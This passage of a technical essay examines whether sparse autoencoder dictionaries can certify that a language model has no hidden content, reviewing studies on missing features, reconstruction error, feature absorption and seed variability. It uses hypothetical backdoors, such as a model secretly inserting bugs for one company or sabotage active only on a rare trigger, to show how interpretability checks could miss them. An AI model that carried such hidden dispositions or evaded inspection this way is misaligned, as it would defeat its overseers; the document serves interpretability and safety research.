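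Taken literally, the constant 0.09 means that an SAE of this kind will fail to explain 9% of the variance, whatever the budget. The group hadn't expected a constant but found that it substantially improved the fit. They suggest that activations may contain other kinds of structure, or noise, that an SAE can't model. A second formula, for SAEs trained until they stop improving, has a higher floor. As the dictionary grows, the FVU levels off at about 0.20 with 32 active latents per token and about 0.16 with 512.

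I would not put much weight on the exact values.

The runs behind the first formula used roughly a billionth to a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's pretraining compute, so using it for *C* = 1 requires extrapolating about 100,000-fold. A better kind of SAE could also change the floor. Still, nothing in these results suggests that the error is approaching zero.

Even a small reconstruction error wouldn't prove the first premise. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary with one active latent per token could reconstruct every activation perfectly by having a separate latent for each possible activation. Such a dictionary would be useless to an inspector, because its latents wouldn't show what different activations have in common.

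Gao and colleagues also measured how much worse GPT-4 predicts text when the SAE's version of its activations replaces the originals. With the SAE in place, GPT-4 predicts text only as well as a model trained with 10% of its pretraining compute. By a more common measure, the SAE recovers 98.2% of the performance that GPT-4 would lose if the activations were all set to zero. But setting them to zero wrecks the model, so even a poor SAE scores well on this measure.

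This result means that the latents miss a good deal of what the model learned, but not that 90% of GPT-4's features are absent. The last stages of pretraining bring small improvements for a lot of compute, so a small loss in accuracy can look like a large loss of compute. Because the figure is an average over ordinary text, very rare content would hardly affect it, and it can't show whether the loss includes anything dangerous.

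For a more direct check, the group listed 61 properties of text that a good dictionary should represent, such as sentiment or the language of a passage, and looked for the single latent that best predicted each one. Larger dictionaries generally did better. Like the borough test, this check covers only properties that researchers thought of, and the group says it relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural.

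Gao and colleagues also found that the text needed to finish training grew more slowly than the number of latents *n*, at about *n*^0.65 for GPT-4. At that rate, 83 times as many latents would need about 1,500 times the compute, rather than 7,000. But they say this pattern must break down eventually, because each latent would learn from fewer and fewer tokens. They also found that larger models need larger dictionaries to reach the same error. Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 are now old models, so a dictionary of the same size would probably cover less of a current model.

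### When new latents go to old features

The calculation for Claude 3 Sonnet treats each feature as a single direction that one latent can capture. Some features may be continuous ranges of directions, known as feature manifolds. For example, a model might represent the days of the week as points on a circle, with midnight on Tuesday between Tuesday and Wednesday. An SAE can cover the circle roughly with a few latents or more finely with many, each active on a small arc.

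This matters because rare features have to compete with common ones for latents. In Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, the competition takes a simple mathematical form. Let *pᵢ* be the probability that feature *i* is present, *nᵢ* the number of latents that the SAE gives it and *Lᵢ*(*nᵢ*) the loss that remains when it is present. Training then roughly solves this problem:

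$$\text{minimise} \sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i n_i = N$$

If every feature is a single direction, a second latent for the same feature doesn't reduce the loss any further than the first. The best use of *N* latents is then to assign one to each of the *N* most common features.

Manifolds can cause an SAE to leave out rare features. Suppose a manifold is present on a tenth of all tokens, and one more latent would reduce its loss on those tokens by 0.001. That latent would reduce the average loss per token by 0.0001. If a single-direction feature is present on one token in a million and its loss starts at 1, a latent for it would reduce the average loss by at most 0.000001. Using the latent on the manifold reduces the loss at least a hundred times more, so the rare feature gets no latent.

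How bad this gets depends on two numbers. The first, α, describes how quickly features become rare: the *i*th most common has a frequency proportional to *i*^−(1+α). The second, β, describes how the loss on a manifold falls as it gets more latents, in proportion to *n*^−β. If β is larger than α, the number of features found grows in step with the number of latents. If β is smaller, the number found grows only as

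$$D(N) \propto N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the exponent is 0.7, so ten times as many latents find only five times as many features. Finding 83 times as many features would take about 550 times as many latents. In a simulation by Michaud and colleagues, an SAE with 100 million latents found just 3 million features, because nearly all of the other latents went to a single common manifold.

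Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs behave like this. The best argument that they don't comes from the group's own experiments. When they trained SAEs on hollow spheres, where every point is the same distance from the centre, the SAEs could keep using more latents, in some cases over 10,000. But features in real models probably vary in strength as well as direction. When the group allowed for this, the SAEs stopped benefiting after about two latents per dimension, so a manifold like that would take up only a few latents.

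The values of α and β in real models are also uncertain. One estimate of α, between 0.5 and 0.7, comes from how quickly the activation frequencies of Gemma Scope latents fall with rank. The measured slopes were −0.57 and −0.74. By the paper's definition, the slope should be −(1 + α), which would make α negative, so this estimate seems unreliable. Another approach, based on how language models improve with size, gives 0.07 to 0.34, but the paper calls it highly speculative.

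If many latents crowded onto the same manifold, their directions should be nearly identical. Michaud and colleagues found few such latents in the Gemma Scope SAEs they examined. Some SAEs had between 10 and 100 latents with a very close neighbour, but when they checked these in one SAE, all the neighbours were dead. In an image model, a meaningful fraction of latents did have close neighbours, though these may simply have been duplicates.

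The results for Claude 3 Sonnet are also mildly reassuring. Across all three dictionaries, the cutoff frequency fell about as fast as the number of live latents rose. It should have fallen more slowly if manifolds were taking most of the new latents. The comparison covers only a twelvefold range and only concepts with one-word names, so the problem could still appear in much larger dictionaries. Manifolds could make the estimate of 7,000 times the compute too low, but this has not yet been shown.

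### More layers, fewer latents per layer

A dictionary for one layer can't support a claim about a whole model. Google's *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes a public release of SAEs for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters. The release also includes SAEs adapted to chat, which were trained further on the models' replies to user prompts. This addresses a weakness of the Sonnet study, whose training text had no conversations in the format that Claude uses.

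The individual dictionaries are much smaller than Anthropic's or OpenAI's.

| Source | Model | Layers | Latents in the largest dictionary for a layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet | One, in the middle | 34 million |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-4 | One, five-sixths of the way through | 16 million |
| McDougall and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B | All | 256,000 |
| McDougall and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B | Four | 1 million |

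In announcing the release, Google DeepMind (2025) used the phrase "Full coverage at scale" to mean that it has tools for every model in the Gemma 3 family, not that every feature of a model has a latent. If the frequency rule for Claude 3 Sonnet also applies to Gemma 3, a dictionary with 256,000 live latents would have an even chance of including a concept that appears once in 256,000 tokens. The dictionaries with a million latents would have the same chance of including a concept that appears once in a million tokens. A London street appears far less often than either.

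Adding up the latents from every layer doesn't solve this, because the residual stream carries information forward and dictionaries for different layers often contain the same concept. McDougall and colleagues found such repeats when they tried to build multi-layer dictionaries by joining single-layer ones, and they had to develop a way to leave them out. The multi-layer dictionaries help with features that a model spreads over several layers. Those for the 27B model cover four layers and have up to a million latents.

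### Whether the missing features matter

A defender of the first premise could reply that the dictionary only needs to hold every *relevant* feature, since an inspector looking for sabotage doesn't need latents for coffee shops. Deception, secrecy and sabotage are common subjects in ordinary text, so by the frequency rule even a modest dictionary should have latents for them. The Sonnet dictionaries do have latents for deception and secrecy.

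There is also some evidence that latents generalise beyond the text used to train them. Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs on text alone, but many latents respond to images of the concepts they respond to in text. A latent for security vulnerabilities responds both to discussions of them and to vulnerable code. The researchers therefore hope that an SAE trained on abstract discussion of a danger will catch specific instances of it, but they describe these observations as very preliminary.

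This reply works well for broad concepts but less well for hidden content, which tends to be specific. The inspector needs to find a disposition to sabotage particular work under particular conditions, not just the concept of sabotage, and that disposition could be far rarer than the word. Suppose a model learned it from 1,000 examples in 10 trillion tokens of training text, and represents it on one token per example. It would then occur on one in 10 billion tokens. By the frequency rule, an SAE trained on similar text would need about 10 billion live latents for an even chance of learning it.

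The frequency rule may not apply to dispositions, since Templeton and colleagues tested it only on the names of things. A disposition that affects everything a model does would be common in its activations even if it were rare in the training text, so a small dictionary might well include it. The worst case for the first premise is a disposition that is active only on a rare trigger.

### Concepts without a latent of their own

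Templeton and colleagues also argue in the dictionary's favour that a concept without its own latent may still be present in the reconstruction, because several latents together can express it. A latent for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York state would together identify New York City. Combinations of latents for London, local government and a part of the city might represent the 13 or so missing boroughs in the same way.

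The dictionary could lack a latent for a borough for two reasons. The model may represent the borough as a combination of more general features, in which case there is no borough feature for the dictionary to miss. Or the model may have a specific feature for the borough, which the SAE approximates with the nearest latents it has. The borough test can't distinguish these cases. Researchers could replace the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and see whether the model can still answer questions about the borough. If it can, the latents carry the information in one of these two ways.

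So the borough result doesn't prove that the dictionary has lost 40% of what Claude 3 Sonnet knows about London's boroughs. But if latents can express a dangerous concept in combination, checking them one at a time isn't enough to certify that the concept is absent. Features were listed so that an inspector could check each of them once. Now the inspector would also have to check combinations, and the 12 million live latents in the largest dictionary form nearly 300 quintillion (3 × 10²⁰) groups of three.

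Suppose a model secretly adds bugs to its code when it works for a particular company. It might represent this with latents for the company, errors in code and secrecy. An inspector would expect a capable model to have all three, so would have no reason to flag any of them. A news report about a cover-up of faulty software at the same company could activate the same three latents, so seeing them active together wouldn't show that the model was doing anything wrong.

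The inspector could save effort by checking only the combinations that occur in a large sample of text. This would be sensible for studying the model's ordinary behaviour, but the sample probably wouldn't include a combination that occurs only on a rare trigger. To find it, the inspector would have to search through inputs, which the list of features was supposed to make unnecessary.

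## What the reconstruction leaves out

The second premise is that the reconstruction error contains nothing that matters. If a London borough has no latent of its own, its representation might be spread over several latents, or it might be in the part of the activation that the SAE doesn't reconstruct. An inspector could read every latent without learning anything about that part.

Developers usually report the size of the error as the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) or its complement, the share of variance explained. Variance measures the size of a signal, and a model can respond strongly to a small signal. So even if a dictionary explains 99% of the variance, more than 1% of what the model is doing could be hidden.

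### A small signal with a large effect

Suppose the activations at some layer have a total variance of 10,000. Along one direction the activation is always +1 or −1, with equal probability. That direction has a variance of 1, which is 0.01% of the total. Call the value along it *t*, and suppose the later layers use it to answer a yes-or-no question:

$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-8t}}$$

The model says yes with probability 99.97% when *t* is +1 and 0.03% when *t* is −1.

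Suppose an SAE rebuilds every other direction perfectly and always sets *t* to its average, zero. The SAE explains 99.99% of the variance. But if its reconstruction replaces the activation, the probability of a yes is 50% on every input, because the missing 0.01% contained all the information that determined the answer.

Training can favour this outcome, because a latent for *t* would reduce the squared error by only 1, which is less than its sparsity penalty if λ is above 1. If 100 active latents account for the rest of the variance, each reduces the squared error by about 100 on average, so keeping them would still lower the total loss with λ well above 1.

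To bound the effect of an error *e*, an inspector also needs to know how sensitive the model is to it. If the later layers compute some output as the dot product of the activation with a vector of weights *w*, the error changes that output by

$$|w \cdot e| \le \lVert w \rVert\,\lVert e \rVert$$

In the example, an error of length 1 with a weight of 8 is enough to decide the answer. The FVU depends on the length of *e* but not on *w*. In a real model, the later layers are nonlinear, so the sensitivity to *e* also varies between inputs.

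The FVU is also an average, so losing everything on one token in a million would typically add only about 0.0001% to it.

### What the error is made of

A high score therefore can't establish the second premise. The error might still be harmless if it were just noise. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) examines what the error contains for SAEs on Google's Gemma 2 models and Meta's Llama 3.1. The paper uses "dark matter" to mean all the variance that an SAE leaves unexplained, which is broader than Olah's use of the term for undiscovered features.

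They tested how well a linear map could predict the error from the original activation. If an SAE ignores some direction completely, the error along it is simply the activation's own component, and a linear map predicts it perfectly. If the SAE sometimes rebuilds the direction and sometimes doesn't, the error depends on the activation in a more complicated way. Writing *B* for the best linear map, they divided the error into two parts:

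$$x - \hat{x} = \underbrace{Bx}_{\text{linear error}} + \underbrace{(x - \hat{x} - Bx)}_{\text{nonlinear error}}$$

The map, fitted on 150,000 activations and tested on another 97,000, accounted for between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE, and for less in wider dictionaries. The size of the error was easier to predict. For most of the SAEs, a linear formula accounted for 70% to 95% of the variance in the error's squared length. Larger SAEs also did badly on the same tokens as smaller ones.

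An inspector could use this to flag the tokens that the dictionary is likely to reconstruct worst. But a token with a small error isn't necessarily safe, for the reason given above, and a larger dictionary may not help much with the flagged tokens.

To see what would happen with much wider dictionaries, Engels and colleagues looked at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, using SAEs with about 60 active latents per token. The nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as the dictionaries widened, while the total error fell towards a floor. They fitted a horizontal line to the nonlinear error and a power law plus a constant to the total. The floor of the total was higher than the horizontal line, which gives three components:

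- Absent features make up the error above the floor, which shrinks as the SAE gets more latents.
- The linear error that remains is the gap between the floor and the horizontal line.
- The nonlinear error is everything below the horizontal line.

As an invented example, suppose the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is 0.30 and an unlimited number of latents would lower it only to a floor of 0.20. Absent features then account for the 0.10 difference. If the nonlinear error is 0.15, the remaining 0.05 is linear error that adding latents would not remove.

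The real floor is an extrapolation, like the one Gao and colleagues fitted for GPT-4, and it assumes that the nonlinear error stays constant at untested widths. In some other layers, Engels and colleagues found that this error fell somewhat as the dictionary grew, although they had too few SAEs there to be sure. So these fits are decent evidence that widening the dictionary won't remove the error at this layer, and weaker evidence about the rest of the model.

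### Whether the nonlinear error is empty

The absent features raise the problem with the first premise again, because they have no latent. The other two components are harder to interpret. Engels and colleagues propose treating an activation as a sparse sum of features plus a dense component, meaning anything that a few directions can't capture. The dense component could be noise or information the model stores in some other form. The SAE then adds its own errors by getting the directions or strengths of the learned features slightly wrong.

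They suspect that these added errors make up most of the nonlinear part. If so, the nonlinear part doesn't consist mainly of undiscovered features, which would be good news for an inspector. To check whether their method can tell the components apart, they built artificial activations from a known set of latents. They added noise to the activations to imitate a dense component, and to the reconstructions to imitate the SAE's own mistakes. Their estimates correlated with the two kinds of noise at 0.98 and 0.90. However, the method didn't work as expected on activations built from random directions, so it depends on real activations resembling sums of SAE latents.

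Three further experiments compare the linear and nonlinear errors. The first uses the fact that a linear formula can predict the squared length of a sum of perpendicular features if each feature has a fixed strength when present. Suppose one feature has strength 3 and another has strength 4. The possible activations are (3, 0), (0, 4) and (3, 4), and their dot products with (3, 4) are 9, 16 and 25, which equal their squared lengths. Across 329 SAEs, such formulas generally worked less well for the nonlinear error than for the linear error, which suggests that the nonlinear error contains fewer ordinary features.

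In the second experiment, Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each kind of error from a dictionary with 16,000 latents. The SAE for the linear error left 54% of the variance unexplained, compared with 59% for the nonlinear error, and its latents scored about five percentage points higher on automated tests of interpretability. These differences are in the expected direction but small. The nonlinear error still has a good deal of structure, since an SAE can explain 41% of its variance.

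The third experiment kept the dictionary's directions fixed and used a slower, better method to choose the active latents and their strengths. This reduced the total FVU by 3% to 5% but left the nonlinear error almost unchanged. Poorly chosen latents and strengths are therefore probably not the main source of the nonlinear error, since a better choice should have reduced it. The error could still come from slightly wrong directions, which this method doesn't correct.

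Even if the SAE introduces all of the nonlinear error, that error can still contain information missing from the reconstruction. The three-latent dictionary in the first section rebuilt both (2, 0.5) and (2, −0.5) as (2, 0), leaving errors of (0, 0.5) and (0, −0.5). Over the six activations in that sample, the best linear map accounts for only 4% of the error, so this method would classify nearly all of it as nonlinear. An exact reconstruction needs a little of *d*₂ for the first activation and a little of *d*₃ for the second. Both latents were in the dictionary, but the encoder left them inactive. Only the error showed which one should have been weakly active, and a model could base a decision on that information.

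Training an SAE on a narrower range of text seems to help mainly with the linear error. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained SAEs for Gemma 2 on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. These SAEs explained 15% to 20% more variance than the general-purpose Gemma Scope SAEs. Less of their remaining error was linearly predictable, so a greater share of it was nonlinear. O'Neill and colleagues conclude that a reasonably sized SAE can learn all the features that a specialised subject requires. That seems too strong, because they haven't shown that the nonlinear error contains nothing the model uses. A general-purpose model would also need a separate SAE for every subject.

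### Whether the model uses the error

For a certificate, what the error contains matters less than whether it affects the model's output. Engels and colleagues tested this by replacing activations in Gemma 2 9B with the SAE's reconstruction and then adding back either the linear or the nonlinear error. Each restored a share of the lost text-prediction accuracy roughly proportional to its size. The nonlinear error therefore affects the model's predictions, whatever its origin.

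In a 2024 experiment described by Engels and colleagues, Wes Gurnee replaced a model's activations with SAE reconstructions and found that this increased the model's prediction loss more than random errors of the same length did. This could mean that SAEs are especially likely to lose the information the model relies on most.

Two later studies, one by Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel and the other by Daniel Lee and Heimersheim, compared SAE errors with a different baseline. They moved GPT-2's activations in the direction of the difference between two real activations, instead of in a random direction. Against this baseline, the SAE errors no longer looked unusually damaging.

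The choice of baseline matters because a random change is spread over every dimension. The smallest GPT-2 has 768 dimensions, so a random change puts on average only 1/768 of its squared length, or 0.13%, along any particular direction. If a model is sensitive to relatively few directions, most of a random change has no effect. The difference between two real activations lies along directions in which activations vary, and the model is more likely to be sensitive to those.

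The later studies therefore weaken the claim that SAE errors are especially harmful. But they don't support the second premise, because an error that affects the model about as much as a real difference between two texts is far from random noise.

### When one direction dominates the score

In the earlier example, one direction held only 0.01% of the variance. Some real models have the reverse problem, where one direction is so large that everything else is tiny by comparison. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports that an SAE for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance in its activations but missed 33% of the variance outside a single direction.

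The cause is a known quirk of transformers. On a few tokens, often including the first in a text, early layers write enormous values into a few dimensions. Other tokens can then attend to these tokens by default, when nothing else is more useful. These values can be nearly the same whatever the text is about, but they are so large that most of the variance in the activations lies along one direction, the first principal component. Delisle and Tan call the variance outside this direction content variance.

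If the dominant direction has a share *w* of the total variance, then

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w\,\text{FVU}_{\text{dominant}} + (1 - w)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{content}}$$

In Qwen-2.5-7B, *w* is 99.888%, which leaves 0.112% for content. The SAE rebuilds the dominant direction almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero. The second term is 0.00112 × 0.33, or about 0.0004, so the SAE explains 99.96% of the variance. An SAE that rebuilt only the dominant direction would still explain 99.89%.

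The other models in the study have the same problem to different degrees.

| Model | Variance along the dominant direction | Total variance unexplained | Content variance unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33% |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.4% | 14% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.8% | 26% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.9% | 23% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 1.3% | 28% |
| Pythia-160M | 93.1% | 1.0% | 15% |
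| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 2.0% | 11% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 4.7% | 21% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.7% | 22% |

By the usual score, the Qwen SAE is the best of the nine. By the content score it is the worst.

The dominant direction also uses up many of the latents, of which each SAE could activate at most 64 per token. On the 1.9% of tokens with very large activations in Qwen-2.5-7B, about 63 of the 64 were at least partly aligned with the dominant direction, which left almost none to represent the content of those tokens. On ordinary tokens, about 27 were aligned this way.

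Delisle and Tan's fix is to remove the dominant direction before training the SAE, then add it back to the reconstruction. For Qwen-2.5-7B, this reduced the unexplained content variance from 33% to 22%, and replacing the model's activations with the reconstruction did 44% less damage to its predictions. The other models improved less. With the fix, the nine SAEs still left between 11% and 28% of the content variance unexplained.

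These small SAEs were each trained on 5 million tokens of Wikipedia text, with four times as many latents as the model has dimensions, so the 33% is weak evidence about the best available dictionaries. In public releases, the gap between the two scores depends heavily on how the developers handled the very large activations. In the original Gemma Scope, the FVU for content is about 1.02 to 1.05 times the total, so the Gemma 2 results above are not an artefact of these activations. The median ratio is 2.1 in Gemma Scope 2 and about 99 in Qwen Scope, a release for Qwen models. The Qwen Scope ratio falls to about 1.03 without the very large activations, which its developers also removed in training.

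A developer could therefore avoid this confusion by reporting both scores. But the content score still measures variance, and a direction that accounts for very little of the content's variance could determine what the model does.

### Running only the explained part

A developer could run only the part of a model that people understand, which would avoid the question of what the error contains. If people understand 99.9% of the model, any deception circuit or other content in the remaining 0.1% would never affect the output.

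If an SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation for every token at some layer, later layers get information only through the latents. The second premise would then be true by construction at that layer, because the developer would have deleted the reconstruction error.

The obvious problem is worse performance, as in GPT-4's drop to the level of a model trained with a tenth of its compute. In the nine smaller models that Delisle and Tan studied, replacing one layer's activations with their reconstruction raised the average loss by between 0.08 and 0.24. Those increases lower the geometric average of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token by 8% to 21%. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAE that explained 99.96% of the variance lowered this average by about 11%. Replacing the activations at every layer would presumably reduce performance a good deal more.

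Deleting the error doesn't guarantee that a model has no hidden content, even if a developer is willing to accept the weaker model that results. The reconstruction can still carry more information than the labels on its latents suggest. For example, an inspector reads that the latent for software testing is active, but the later layers also receive its exact strength. If 100 latents are active and each can be weak or strong without changing its label, then 2¹⁰⁰ patterns (about 10³⁰) share the same list of labels, and the later layers could respond differently to some of them.

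Latents can also jointly reconstruct a direction that none of them represents. For example, if two latents have the directions (0.5, 0.87) and (0.5, −0.87) and both are active with strength 2, their contributions sum to (2, 0). This reconstruction points along the horizontal axis, although each latent's direction is 60 degrees away from it.

Delisle and Tan found that this happens in trained SAEs. In each of ten models, between 38 and 106 latents were partly aligned with the dominant direction, and together they helped to rebuild it. Five of the ten dictionaries had no latent closely aligned with it. An inspector checking those dictionaries one latent at a time would find no single latent for the largest signal in the model, even though the reconstruction reproduces that signal almost perfectly. A direction can therefore be reconstructed without having a latent of its own, although the dominant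 direction is an extreme case because of its size, and nobody has shown that a concealed goal would be reconstructed in the same way.

An SAE at one layer restricts what the later layers receive, but it leaves their weights unchanged and uninspected. Those layers could still turn a combination of harmless-looking latents into a harmful output. To run only what people understand, a developer would have to replace the model's computations as well as its activations.

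### Replacement models and error nodes

Anthropic has tried a version of this for research. *Circuit Tracing* (2025), by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, describes a replacement model in which a more readable network, called a cross-layer transcoder, replaces the feed-forward layers, the parts of a transformer that process each token separately. The transcoder resembles an SAE, but it takes the input to a feed-forward layer and uses a few active latents to predict the outputs of that layer and later ones.

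For an 18-layer research model, the largest of these replacements matched the original's most likely next token on about half of a varied set of prompts. Some of the mismatches may be harmless, such as a choice between two synonyms. But over a reply of several hundred tokens, the two models would almost certainly produce different text. A developer who wanted to deploy the replacement would have to test it as a new and less capable model.

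The replacement also doesn't explain attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens, because it keeps attention in its original form. A hidden behaviour that depends on which earlier tokens the model attends to could therefore go undetected.

To study how the original model answers a particular prompt, the researchers copy its attention patterns into the replacement. They also add an error node for each token and layer, equal to the difference between the feed-forward layer's true output and the predicted one. The corrected replacement then matches the original exactly on that prompt. They then graph how latents influence one another and the answer. Error nodes have arrows leading out but none leading in, because the method doesn't explain what produced the errors.

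The graph shows an inspector how much of a given answer depends on the unexplained part. If a suspicious answer depends mostly on error nodes, the latents don't explain it. But each graph covers a single prompt, and the error nodes take new values on the next one. Even if they are small on every traced prompt, they could be large on a trigger that nobody has tried.

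## Whether the learned features are the model's own units

The third premise is that an SAE's latents are the model's own units. This could be false even if the dictionary had no missing latents and no reconstruction error, because the same activation can be divided in more than one way. For example, (2, 2) is the sum of (2, 0) and (0, 2), but also of (3, 1) and (−1, 1), and we can't tell from the activation alone which division the model uses. If the dictionary divides activations differently from the model, it may split a dangerous unit across harmless-looking latents or include it in a latent with a harmless label.

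### The strong feature hypothesis

Smith accepts that models represent many features as directions, but doubts that they represent everything this way and compute only by operating on these directions. Much work on SAEs also assumes that each direction has a single meaning, which a person can understand without looking at the rest of the model. The strong feature hypothesis combines this assumption with the claim Smith doubts. If it is true, a large enough catalogue of directions and their meanings would describe a model completely.

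Enumeration needs both the strong claim and the assumption about meaning to be true. If the strong claim is false, the catalogue could omit a tacit disposition, like the chess program's rule for knights. If the assumption about meaning is false, the catalogue could contain a dangerous feature that no inspector would recognise. Smith's example is the counter in a program's loop, a real variable with a simple job. The counter isn't a property of the program's input or output, so someone who looked only at the inputs that change it would struggle to tell what it does. A model that waited for several conditions before misbehaving might use a variable like this to keep track of them.

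A unit's meaning may also depend on where the model uses it. In small language models, Smith found latents that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural in one kind of sentence. But many of them seemed to have a more specific role in the texts that activated them most across the whole dataset. A label written from those texts would miss the grammatical role.

Smith's argument is mostly conceptual and doesn't prove the hypothesis false for any particular model. Experiments can test the narrower question of whether SAEs learn the same set of units when researchers change settings unrelated to the model, such as dictionary size.

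### Dictionaries of different sizes

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its members can't be divided further). They compared eight SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents for the smallest GPT-2 model, and two SAEs from Gemma Scope.

A larger dictionary might contain only finer versions of the latents in a smaller one, which researchers call splitting, or it might contain information that the smaller one lacks. The San Francisco latents in Claude 3 Sonnet are an example of splitting. To tell the two cases apart, Leask and colleagues add a latent from the larger SAE to the smaller one and measure the reconstruction error, a method they call stitching. The error falls if the latent carries new information and rises if the smaller SAE already had that information, because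 the stitched SAE counts it twice. For example, if an activation has a component of 2 in some direction and both SAEs reconstruct it correctly, the stitched version has a component of 4, and the squared error rises from 0 to 4.

Testing every combination would take too long, so they used cosine similarity as a shortcut. It is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. In GPT-2, latents in the larger dictionary tended to carry new information if their similarity to every latent in the smaller one was below 0.7. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 (43%) had no close counterpart in the smallest. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure". The smallest SAE's error was 22% higher when this latent was active than when it was inactive, while the error of the SAE that had the latent was 13% higher.

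These new latents are further evidence that small dictionaries are incomplete. The third premise has a different problem. Some latents in the larger dictionaries resembled several latents in a smaller one at once, as if they combined them. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes separately. A dictionary with six latents can match these units, but needs two active latents for a blue square. A dictionary with nine latents can have one for each coloured shape, so a blue square needs only one active latent, and the sparsity term favours this dictionary even though the model has six units.

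To see whether large dictionaries do this, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 latent directions of a GPT-2 dictionary instead of on the model's activations. It had 2,304 meta-latents and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. The latent for Albert Einstein decomposed into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. As a check, they gave a language model descriptions of one latent's meta-latents and had it pick that latent from five options. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

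However, the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the Einstein latent could include something specific to Einstein that the meta-latents miss. Leask and colleagues studied only two models and did not test very large dictionaries, and they are unsure whether canonical units exist.

Their advice to SAE users is to try several sizes and pick the one that suits the task. This is sensible for finding clues, but it doesn't help an inspector show that something is absent. A dictionary may have no latent for concealed sabotage only because, at that size, it represents the concept through separate latents for secrecy and sabotage. A larger dictionary might combine them into one latent, which would make the inspector's job easier. But a combination that appears only on a rare trigger would probably stay split across separate latents, since giving it its own would barely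 reduce the training loss.

### When a specific latent takes over a general one

A latent may also match a general concept on most inputs but fail to activate on some where the concept is present. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to a specific latent that takes over the general concept's direction, and calls it absorption.

In one Gemma Scope dictionary, latent 6510 seems to represent "starts with S". It activates on most tokens that start with S, but not on "short", although the model can spell that word. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", activates instead. The cosine similarity between its direction and the "starts with S" direction is only about a fifth of latent 6510's, but latent 1085 activates about five times as strongly, so it contributes roughly the same amount of "starts with S". When Chanin and colleagues switched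 latent 1085 off, the model's preference for S as the first letter fell sharply. When they removed the "starts with S" component from its direction before switching it off, there was no longer a significant effect. The model was therefore using the concept even though the latent that appeared to represent it was inactive.

The sparsity term encourages this whenever one feature implies another. Let *f*₁ be the direction for "starts with S" and *f*₂ the direction for "short", with both of length one and perpendicular. The word "short" then gives the activation *f*₁ + *f*₂. Let δ be the degree of absorption, from 0 for none to 1 for full. The first latent has the direction *f*₁ and the second has the direction *f*₂ + δ*f*₁. On "short", their activations are

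$$z_1 = 1 - \delta, \qquad z_2 = 1$$

and the reconstruction is

$$\hat{x} = (1-\delta)f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2$$

This is exact for every δ, so absorption adds no reconstruction error. But the total activation on this input falls from 2 to 1 as δ rises from 0 to 1. In a toy experiment by Chanin and colleagues, the general feature was present on 25% of inputs and the specific one on 5%, always together with the general one. The average total activation of the two latents is

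$$0.20 \times 1 + 0.05 \times (2 - \delta)$$

Full absorption lowers this from 0.30 to 0.25. An SAE trained on these inputs learned the absorbed solution. When the features occurred independently, the same kind of SAE recovered them all perfectly.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested on real models, including hundreds of publicly released ones. Wider and sparser SAEs showed more absorption. Their measure probably underestimates the problem, because it counts only cases where a single latent absorbs the feature and the general latents are completely inactive. In another toy experiment, the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time. When both features were present, the general latent still activated at about two-thirds of its usual strength.

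If a deception latent fires, a researcher has a clue worth following, even if absorption makes the latent miss other cases. Those missed cases matter most for a claim that deception is absent. Suppose every phishing email in an SAE's training text is deceptive. The phishing latent could absorb the direction for deception, leaving the deception latent inactive on phishing emails. An inspector would probably still notice the active phishing latent. But a latent labelled "expense reports" could also carry deception, and the inspector couldn't tell this from the label, just as they couldn't tell from the label "short" that a latent also carries a first letter.

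### Different runs, different latents

If latents were the model's own units, two SAEs trained the same way on the same model should find mostly the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, using two SAEs for the small language model Pythia-160M. Each SAE had 32,768 latents, and both were trained on the same text in the same order. They differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights.

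The researchers paired each latent in one dictionary with one in the other to maximize the average similarity. They counted a pair as shared if the encoder and decoder weights gave the same pairing, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both. Only 42% of the latents were shared. For dictionaries with 131,000 latents, trained on the larger model Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared.

Training more SAEs only slowly reduced the share of latents found in a single dictionary. Across nine SAEs for the Pythia model, about 35% of an average dictionary's latents appeared in none of the other eight, or about 11,500 latents per dictionary and 103,000 in total. An inspector who read only one of the nine dictionaries would miss about 92,000 of these. The best-fitting curve for this share levels off above zero, which suggests that each new run would keep adding latents no other run had found.

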